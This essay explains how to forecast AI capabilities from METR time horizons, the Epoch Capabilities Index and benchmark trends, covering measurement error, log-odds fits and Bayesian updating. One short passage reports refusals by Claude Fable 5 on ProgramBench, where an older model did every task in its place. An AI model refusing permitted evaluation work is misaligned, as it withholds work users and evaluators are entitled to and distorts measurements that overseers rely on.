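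The third set came with METR's update of 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and harder tasks, including some that call for judgment and have no automatic score. On the tasks with checkable answers, they found horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is nearly three and a half eight-hour days, somewhat less than the working week that Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

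A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is much shorter than the seven months in the original paper, but longer than the 89 days from version 1.1 and almost the same as the 109 days that the original tasks gave for models since 2024. These fits use different tasks and models, so the numbers don't show a slowdown since January. But the 89- and 109-day figures make it hard to argue for a further speed-up by comparing 3.6 months with seven.

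### Where the tasks run out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model passed every task, the formula would keep fitting better as the horizon h increased, with no upper limit, and any horizon well beyond the longest tasks would be consistent with the data. METR's estimates therefore become very uncertain at the point where an ordinary benchmark would saturate.

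METR reached that point in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so the result depended on a handful of passes and failures. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier takes nearly ten months to advance that much. METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Lee had reported a milder case in April, when METR's Joel Becker said that a single task more or less could have put Claude Opus 4.6 at 8 hours or at 20.

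A month after Mythos Preview, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its launch but gave no horizon. Staff ran it on 38 of their hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. That judgement may well be right, but forecasters cannot check a prediction against it because it is not a measurement.

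The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but it is hard to time people doing them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts at least $32,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers at such prices, because many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks. METR has raised the limit on the task lengths it can measure, but the human times near that limit are largely estimates. Even in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates.

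### Errors in the human times

METR measured how accurate such estimates are, using tasks for which it also had real attempts. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of what METR considered the true time, while about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of about three.

Random errors of this size tend to inflate the scores of the strongest models. Overestimating a task's time moves it up the list, so the tasks listed as longest are likely to include many whose times are too high. The strongest models then get credit for finishing "20-hour" tasks that really take 12. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few greatly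 overestimated tasks are not responsible for the high scores.

Discarding failed attempts, by contrast, lowers the estimated horizons. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But a programmer who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, and the average of the successful times ignores this. ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published on LessWrong on 29 November, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If this increase and METR's 30% correction are both about right, they largely cancel out.

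The same reanalysis accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's published intervals treat as exact, and this made the intervals 14% wider. A systematic error in those times would have a far larger effect. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than the people they represent, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's 214-minute horizon could then be anything from an hour and a half to a little over eight hours.

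The doubling times, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Multiplying all the human times by 2.3 multiplies every model's horizon by 2.3, which raises the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by a little over four months. It does not change a forecast of the ratio between the next model's horizon and the last one's.

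An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, and nobody has ruled one out. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, though the published data can't test this. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related worry about the longer tasks that nobody was timed on. Consistently over- or underestimating their lengths would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The November set relies more on estimates than the earlier sets did, so it is more vulnerable to this error.

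METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount, which could be wrong even if the human times were perfect. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that a 30-minute task was not much harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line on all twelve measures they used.

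Most of the gap between GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes and o1's, which Lee puts at 40, lies in that flat stretch, so the chart probably overstates the progress between the two models. Above half an hour the relation is close to a straight line again, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But they see no reason to expect the line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. Horizons could jump with little gain in ability if the relation is flat there, or stall while models keep improving if it is steep.

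### What the hours do not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a person, though many readers think they measure how long a model can work alone. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, partly because it can often write in one go what a programmer builds up by trial and error. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

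METR's human testers are also new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. This makes a model's horizon a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's day it could take over.

The time horizon is also less useful for work that is worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Putting 99% into the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds, but that number is worthless because it comes from extending the curve far beyond what the data can support. METR estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

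Horizons also vary with the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In some fields, the time a task takes a person hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it. In METR's note on limits, the main author says he still doesn't know why.

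METR is somewhat reassured because horizons also grow exponentially in other fields. A critic writing on Transformer replies that those measurements share the faults of the original: annotators guessed how long many of the tasks take humans, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. This is a good objection, because measurements that share a bias can't confirm one another. But the critic doesn't show whether the bias makes horizons look too long or too short, or that it has changed the rate of growth.

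For practical reasons, METR needs tasks that can be scored automatically, and any such task also suits the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. METR's tasks are therefore close to what the models have practised most. In its original paper, METR found that models performed much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure. In later work, models did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program.

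Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to estimate the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. He compares horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about their employees' use of AI. He finds that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, he inferred his horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relation between that index and METR's horizons, rather than taking them from METR's measurements. The 80% horizon is also the less reliable one. One of his reconstructions comes to 26.7 hours, and its closeness to METR's 27 is a coincidence. The ratios are too uncertain to use for correcting a horizon, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

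The meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear as horizons lengthen. A person can do every task in METR's earlier sets alone from written instructions, but most projects that occupy people for months involve colleagues, feedback and changes of plan. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace someone who reports to a manager every week, or that it could replace someone who works for three years without guidance. METR had no tasks in which a model works back and forth with a person, so it could not determine which interpretation was right.

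## Predicting the next model's scores from the trend

Epoch AI forecasts its capabilities index by fitting a straight line to the release dates and scores of the reasoning models that set a record. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026.

Such a line needs only dates and scores, but it predicts only a general score. Someone who wants to know how well the next model will find security holes or fix software needs a forecast for a particular benchmark. Forecasters have three main ways of working:

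| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier line | Dates and scores of past record-holders | The best score on a given date |
| Training computation | An estimate of the computation used in training | The score of a model trained with that much |
| Two steps | Dates, a general measure of capability, and past results on one benchmark | The best score on that benchmark on a given date |

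### Percentages and log-odds

A straight line suits the index because the index has no maximum. On a test scored in percentages, a rising line eventually predicts scores above 100%. For example, if the best score rises from 10% to 20% in six months, a line that adds 10 points every six months predicts 60% two years after the second score and 110% four and a half years after it.

Forecasters avoid this by converting each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the quantity that Epoch AI and METR also use in their formulas. They extend the line in log-odds and convert the result back to a percentage:

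| Time after the 20% score | Line in percentages | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 36% |
| 12 months | 40% | 56% |
| 18 months | 50% | 74% |
| 24 months | 60% | 87% |

The conversion also changes which past gains look large:

| Rise in score | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 0.71 |

A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of tasks a model can do, and in log-odds it is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12% is also 2 percentage points, but in log-odds it is less than a third as large as the rise from 2% to 4%. A rise from 96% to 98% halves the failures and is as large in log-odds as the rise from 2% to 4%.

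Log-odds also magnify the effect of luck on scores near 0% and 100%. On a test of 50 questions, 2% is one right answer and 4% is two, so a single lucky answer could account for the entire 0.71 difference in log-odds. A perfect score, such as the 100% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, has no finite log-odds.

### Six ways to reach a benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods. Each starts from a model's release date or its training computation, then predicts the benchmark score either directly or by first estimating one of two general measures of capability.

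The direct methods fit an S-curve to the scores:

score = σ(a × input + b)

The two-step methods fit a straight line and then an S-curve:

capability = c × input + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

Here σ is the logistic function from Epoch's formula, and the other letters are fitted parameters. A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, so the formulas already contain the conversion.

The researchers fitted the straight line only to frontier models. A model counted as frontier if no earlier model had beaten it or, when the input was computation, if no model trained with less computation had beaten it. They fitted the S-curve to every model, assuming that frontier and other models with the same capability would get the same benchmark score. This gave them far more data for the S-curve than the frontier models alone.

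Each benchmark needs its own S-curve. In data Epoch AI published on its index, GPT-5 mini at medium effort had a capability score of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, but only 19% on FrontierMath.

One of the two general measures is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. A model's rating rises when it wins, and by more when it beats a highly rated opponent. The other measure, PC-1, is a sum of benchmark scores, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. PC-1 saturates when its benchmarks do, while Elo ratings don't saturate but are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

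Training computation takes more work to measure. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. Developers often train a small model on more text than would be efficient, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards, so the raw count overstates how good such a model should be. To correct for this, the researchers used a standard formula for a model's loss, its error in predicting text:

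L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E, A, B, α and β are constants from earlier experiments.

They calculated each model's expected loss, found the combination of N and D that would give the same loss with the least computation, and counted that computation as 6 × N × D. They used its logarithm as their input.

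This count leaves out reinforcement learning and the effort setting, which matter a great deal for reasoning models. It also leaves out better software, which Ho and colleagues estimate cuts the computation needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year, so a forecast based on older models of the same size comes out too low. A release date reflects both bigger training runs and better software, and it is public, while companies no longer disclose the training computation of most frontier models.

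### Testing the methods on past models

Pimpale and colleagues tested the six methods on 38 models with published results on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the frontier scores in the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors (root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight), in percentage points:

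| Route to the benchmark score | From computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates predicted scores best with a general measure as an intermediate step. But when the researchers predicted the scores of all the models, not just the frontier ones, release date was the worst single predictor, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for computation, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for PC-1. Companies release weak models at all times, so only the best models' scores closely track release date.

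The researchers made their forecasts by predicting Elo from date, then scores from Elo. Using PC-1 instead of Elo had worked slightly better, but nearly every public frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark results needed for PC-1.

The backtest is better evidence about the next release than about the following year. Some of its test periods were only two months long, few models in each group were on the frontier, and none of the benchmarks tested models as agents. The researchers then used the method to forecast scores on agent benchmarks almost a year ahead.

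### The forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts covered three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a set of hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (a test of machine-learning research, scored so that a human expert gets 1).

Elicitation had a large effect on the forecasts' starting points. For the low-elicitation forecasts, the researchers ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. That is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, which is larger than the log-odds gain from 10% to 20%. The high-elicitation forecasts therefore included the best results on public leaderboards. RE-Bench had no public leaderboard, so it got only a low-elicitation forecast, based on METR's scores for eight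 models.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Date for a higher target (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume high elicitation. With the simple scaffold, the forecast date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was almost two years later, in January 2028. The intervals leave more room for delay than for early arrival, and the one for RE-Bench is so wide that almost any outcome would have fallen within it.

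The best scores on SWE-bench Verified were between the two forecasts. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* puts them at nearly 80% by late November 2025. Companies tune their setups, so the high forecast is the fairer comparison, and it was about 7 points too high, a gap of 0.5 in log-odds. Going from 62% in early 2025 to 87% a year later would have taken a log-odds rise of about 0.12 a month, so progress was roughly four months behind the forecast.

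That forecast was too high, which is surprising because the researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted almost everything to models from before the reasoning era. One possible explanation is that they assumed a maximum score of 100%. If some of the tasks are faulty, the real maximum is lower, and the S-curve overshoots near the top.

Results on the other two benchmarks also surprised some human forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than a large survey's combined forecast. Progress on RE-Bench was slower than two of the organization's own forecasters had expected. These comparisons show that progress on one agent benchmark doesn't reliably predict progress on another, but not whether 66% and 0.73 were too high or too low.

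### From Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2

The release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 makes a good test of the 14-points-a-year line. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 on 9 June, 153 days earlier. The forecast is therefore:

162.5 + 14 × 153 / 365 = 168.4

The choice of growth rate makes little difference to a five-month forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives a rate of about 15 points a year, from an earlier fit that started in April 2024. Using that rate would raise the forecast by only 0.4 points.

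In September, the trend line predicted a score of about 165 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and Lee reported scores of 164 and 166. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, 5.6 points above the forecast, which is almost five months of progress at the usual rate.

But the forecast and the result come from different vintages. Between September and November, Epoch's revisions had raised Fable 5.1 by 2 points and Astra by 3. The corrections below are not Epoch AI's. They are rough arithmetic on its published scores, which it rounds to whole points:

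| Correction | Forecast | Result | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 168.4 | 174 | 5.6 |
| Lower Fable 5.2 by 2 points, the amount Fable 5.1 rose | 168.4 | 172 | 3.6 |
| Lower Fable 5.2 by 3 points, the amount Astra rose | 168.4 | 171 | 2.6 |
| Start from Astra's revised 169 on 3 September | 171.6 | 174 | 2.4 |

If the revision stretched the top of the scale, it would have raised Fable 5.2 more than Astra. Astra's lead over the fixed point at 150 grew from 16 points to 19. Shrinking Fable 5.2's 24-point lead in the same proportion gives a score of about 170, which differs from the trend's prediction by less than 2 points.

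So the real surprise was probably between 2 and 3.5 points, or two to three months of progress, and up to two-thirds of the apparent jump came from changes to the index. The rest is unlikely to be specific to one model, since GPT-6.2 Astra reached about the same level that month.

A forecaster predicting the next record now has to decide whether to start from Fable 5.2's score or from the trend line below it. In Epoch's data, o1, o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored more than a point above the line, and the record after each gained at most half as much as the trend implied. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored more than a point below it, and the records after them gained well over the trend rate. This favours starting from the line, though some of the pattern arises because Epoch fitted the line to these same scores. On this evidence, the next record should be only a small gain over Fable 5.2, unless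 the trend itself has steepened.

### How wide the interval should be

A single predicted score says nothing about how large a miss to expect. Epoch AI therefore publishes a 90% prediction interval around its line, a range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. It resamples the benchmark data 500 times, recalculates every model's score and fits a new line each time. For a record on date t, it then averages the 500 resulting distributions:

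F(score | t) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν((score − a − b × t) / s)

In each resample, a and b are the line's starting level and slope, and s is the typical distance of the records from the line. F_ν is Student's t distribution, a bell curve whose thick tails allow for the small number of records. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the average.

For 9 November the interval was about 164.4 to 173.9. The uncorrected score of 174 is at the very top, but a corrected 171 or 172 is well inside. The interval extends 3.5 points below the trend line and 6 above it, probably because the error ranges skew downwards for the earliest records and upwards for the latest, which makes many of the resampled lines steeper than the central one.

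Epoch's interval assumes the release date is known. Someone forecasting the next record doesn't know that date, but can build a rough interval from three sources of error. The figures come from Epoch's data on the 13 records up to Claude Fable 5, but the calculation is not Epoch's.

| Source of error | Typical size (standard deviation) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 1.0 point | ±1.7 |
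| Scatter around the line | 1.2 points | ±1.9 |
| Measurement of the new model | 2.0 points | ±3.2 |
| All three together | 2.5 points | ±4.1 |

The gaps between records had a standard deviation of 26 days, which equals about 1 point at 14 points a year. The scatter is the typical distance of the records from the line, and the measurement error is based on an assumed interval as wide as Claude Fable 5's. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the total is the square root of 1.0² + 1.2² + 2.0², or about 2.5 points.

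The scatter already contains some measurement error, so the errors are not fully independent and the total is a little too large. The calculation also ignores error in the slope, which makes the total too small, but only slightly over a couple of months.

At the average gap of 53 days, the trend predicts a gain of 2 points, with an error of 4 points either way. This is a weak forecast. Measurement error is the largest source of uncertainty, and without it the range would be about ±2.5 points. The trend is more useful over longer periods because the expected gain grows faster than the error. Between June and the end of December 2026, the trend rises by 8 points, while the full width of Epoch's interval grows only from 8 points to 10.

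The same uncertainty in the index can produce a small or large uncertainty in a benchmark score, depending on the benchmark. On WeirdML, which has a shallow curve and a difficulty of 145, an index score between 164.4 and 173.9 corresponds to an expected score between 82% and 91%. On a hypothetical harder test with a difficulty of 168 and a slope of 0.15, the same range corresponds to an expected score between 37% and 71%. Forecasts are therefore least precise on the tests that best separate new models.

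### A market on the year's highest score

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* provides a crowd's forecast to compare with the trend line. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the prices serve as probabilities.

| Highest score in 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 19 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 160 | 6% | 4% |
| 160 to 165 | 11% | 6% |
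| 165 to 170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170 to 175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180 or more | 14% | 19% |

Spreading the probability evenly within each range gives a median of about 172 in March and 174 in April. No model set a record on the index between those dates. The market had only 28 traders in April, so a few bets could have produced the rise.

The April median was 4 points above Epoch's line for the end of the year, and it matches the 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November. The crowd did better than the line partly because the market settles on Epoch's latest official scores on 31 December, so upward revisions count. Using the September version of the scores, the record would be around 171 or 172, between the line and the crowd's forecast. Traders may have expected revisions, but the prices don't show it.

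The range from 170 to 175 doesn't include 175, so another upward revision of a single point could change which bets win, even without a new model. If Epoch changes what the scores mean, the rules let Eli Lifland, the forecaster who judges the question, adjust them or declare the result ambiguous.

### When extrapolation fails

The switch to reasoning models broke the previous trend. Epoch AI's separate trend line for non-reasoning models rises only 6 points a year. In mid-December 2024 it was at about 134, with an upper limit of 139 for the next record. o1 scored 142.7, more than a year of progress above the line.

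The first reasoning models had shown little sign of a change in the trend. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, its score of 136.6 was 4 points above the old line but still inside the interval. A forecaster could reasonably have treated it as a good result on the existing trend. Epoch fitted the old line using models released as late as February 2025, so a forecaster in September 2024 would have had less data. An interval based on past scatter covers the ordinary differences between releases, but it can't allow for a training method that none of the past models used.

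The second step works poorly for benchmarks with scores near zero or 100%, even when the index forecast is right. Lee put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and Astra at 166. Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard scaffold. There were few results in the middle of the range, so a forecaster would have had to borrow a slope from another benchmark, perhaps the original ARC-AGI's 0.21. At that slope, a gain of four index points would raise the score from 7.8% to 16%. Astra scored 62.7%, which implies a slope of about 0.75. A forecast that the next model will score 99% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be safe but nearly useless, because Astra already saturated that benchmark.

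A line based on release dates also depends on which models companies release and when. At the usual rate of progress, if a company holds back a finished model for three months, the public frontier is 3.5 points lower than it could have been. The record jumps when the company releases the model, although nothing sudden happened in the laboratory. If the company never releases it, as with Claude Mythos 5, the index may never reflect the advance.

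Refusals can also spoil the comparison between a forecast and a result. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so Claude Opus 4.8 did every task in Fable 5's place. A forecaster who predicted Fable 5's score would have been checking the prediction against the older model's score.

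## Telling a real jump or a faster pace from measurement error

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, appeared to more than double the longest time horizon in under three months. METR estimated that it could complete 12-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, compared with about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which held the record in January. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model's horizon could have been barely longer than the old one's or thirteen times as long.

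### How much of a surprise to believe

A forecaster who has both a trend and a new score can combine them in a weighted average. Each number's weight is its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

combined estimate = (forecast / s₁² + score / s₂²) / (1 / s₁² + 1 / s₂²)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the forecast and s₂ is the standard deviation of the score. Horizons grow by doubling, so the calculation uses their base-2 logarithms and measures every standard deviation in doublings.

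- **Forecast:** Opus 4.6 came out about 2.4 months after Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of four months, that is 0.6 doublings, which turns 5 hours into 7.6. Suppose the forecast has a standard deviation of half a doubling.
- **Score:** The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is 3.6 doublings wide. A 95% interval covers about 3.9 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.93 doublings.

The forecast has a precision of 4 and the score has a precision of 1.16, so the score gets 22% of the weight. METR's 12 hours is 0.66 doublings above the forecast, and 22% of that is 0.15 doublings. The combined estimate is therefore 7.6 × 2^0.15, or about 8.4 hours.

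The answer depends on how much the forecaster trusted the trend beforehand:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Weight on METR's score | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 doublings | 7% | 7.8 hours |
| 0.5 doublings | 22% | 8.4 hours |
| 1 doubling | 54% | 9.7 hours |
| 2 doublings | 82% | 11.1 hours |

Half a doubling is a somewhat low estimate of the forecast's error, because Opus 4.5's interval, from 170 to 729 minutes, implies about that much error in the starting point alone. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. The forecast lies below the score, so the shorter side matters more, and using only that side raises the combined estimate to about 9 hours. Given a headline figure of 12 hours, any estimate from 8 to 10 hours is defensible.

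Other results from the same month favour the lower end. METR had first published 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, before the March correction to its fitting procedure. Right after that result, as tdko pointed out, GPT-5.3 got a shorter horizon than GPT-5.2. This was probably noise, because GPT-5.3 Codex set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month. But the record rose by only 1.2 points, about a month of normal progress, and Opus 4.6 set no record there. A large jump in general ability should have shown up on both METR's measure and the index. David Rein of METR also urged caution, writing in a post that Understanding AI quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

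### Ajeya Cotra's two forecasts

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, drew a bolder conclusion from the same model. On 14 January she had forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, but she had gone higher in case the recent, faster pace was real. On 5 March, by then working at METR, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

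She did not take the 12-hour figure literally and based her argument on the hardest tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. She thought that after ten more months of progress, models were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

Opus 4.6 passed 14 of 19 long tasks at least once, which is weaker evidence for a 12-hour horizon than it looks. METR runs each task six times, and a model with a one-in-five chance on every run would pass at least once on 74% of tasks, or 14 out of 19. Opus 4.6 probably did better than one in five, because repeated runs of a task tend to give the same result and it passed four tasks reliably. But its success rate on long tasks could easily fit a horizon well below 12 hours. If a typical task in this group takes 14 hours, and GPT-5's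 slope applies, a model with an 8.4-hour horizon should pass 40% of its runs and a model with a 12-hour horizon 47%. With one run of each of the 19 tasks, the expected number of passes is 7.5 for the first model and 9 for the second. METR's 12-hour estimate already includes Opus 4.6's passes, so a forecaster who starts from that estimate can't count them again.

Cotra also had evidence from agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to a new platform, which would have taken people weeks or months. But these jobs were very precisely specified, and she estimated that the time horizon on such work was already above 100 hours. Her forecast was about the less precisely specified kind of task in METR's set.

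The doubling time mattered more to her forecast than the score of one model. These are the horizons that different starting points and doubling times imply for 31 December 2026:

| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours in November 2025 (Opus 4.5) | 18 hours | 49 hours |
| 8.4 hours in February 2026 (combined estimate) | 24 hours | 55 hours |
| 12 hours in February 2026 (METR's estimate) | 35 hours | 78 hours |

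A forecaster who ignored Opus 4.6 but accepted the four-month doubling time would have had to double the January forecast. Accepting the full 12 hours adds less. Even the highest figure in the table is below 100 hours, so Cotra's new guess required progress to speed up further.

Later results moved in the direction she predicted, but not as far. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours in November, so models passed her January median six weeks early, though 27 hours is well within the range she gave then. Reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take almost two more doublings. The November tasks are new and harder, so the 27-hour result is not directly comparable with earlier scores. But if a model released in autumn achieved it, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that the best model in February had a horizon of 5 to 7 hours on the new tasks. That fits the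 cautious reading of Opus 4.6 better than the 12-hour one.

Cotra also suggested why future horizons might jump without much gain in ability. A project of many months can nearly always be split among several people, although a one-hour debugging job can't usefully be. If that is largely true, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing it. She expected this to work only partly, since people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole. Tom Cunningham, her colleague at METR, proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which grows more slowly than the hours one person would need alone.

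### When GPT-5 looked like a small step

Forecasters can also read too much into a low score. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and METR gave it a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model "a small step for intelligence". In tdko's discussion thread, its 25-minute horizon at 80% success was cited as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating progress whose published curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The scenario's forecasters replied that the curve simplified their model and that the full model could accommodate the result.

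Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the fullest case for revising expectations in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*. He had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by that summer. Instead, horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He noted that a one-time gain with o3, followed by a return to the historical rate, would also fit the data. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, and lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

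GPT-5's score was only weak evidence about the pace. o3 had come out 113 days earlier with a horizon of 94 minutes, so a doubling time of 210 days implied 137 minutes for GPT-5, and one of 120 days implied 181. METR's more exact figure was 138, almost the same as the slower trend's 137, but the interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes. With an error that large, a score of 138 is only about 1.3 times as likely under the slower trend as under the faster one, so a forecaster who began at even odds should have moved to 57% for the slower trend.

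With the scores from METR's January 2026 task set, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 121 for o3, the same test leans slightly the other way, with 53% for the faster trend. These are the doubling times that each step between record-holders implies:

| Step | Days between releases | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 204 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 days | 188 days |
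| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 137 days | 158 days |

On the original tasks, progress seemed slow up to GPT-5 and fast after it, but the new tasks showed the reverse. The models were the same, so neither pattern is good evidence that the pace changed. The two task sets give much more similar results for the total progress over both steps.

Greenblatt's position was less vulnerable to this error than it may seem. He explained in a reply on Redwood Research's blog that his update came mostly from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up. A commenter there raised a different problem that better measurement would not fix. OpenAI may have chosen to sell a small, cheap model that matched its competitors, in which case GPT-5's score didn't measure the best model the company could build.

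### Testing for a change of pace

If two releases can't establish a pace, a longer series might. A breakpoint test compares one straight line through all the scores with a line that bends once:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date, τ is the date of the bend, b is the slope before it and c is the change in slope. To find τ, a computer tries different dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest total squared error.

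The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it has two extra numbers to adjust. The test therefore has to charge for them. A common way is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where the lower value wins:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

In this formula, n is the number of scores, k is the number of adjustable values, and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. To justify including the bend, it has to reduce the squared error by about a third with 13 scores, or a fifth with 30.

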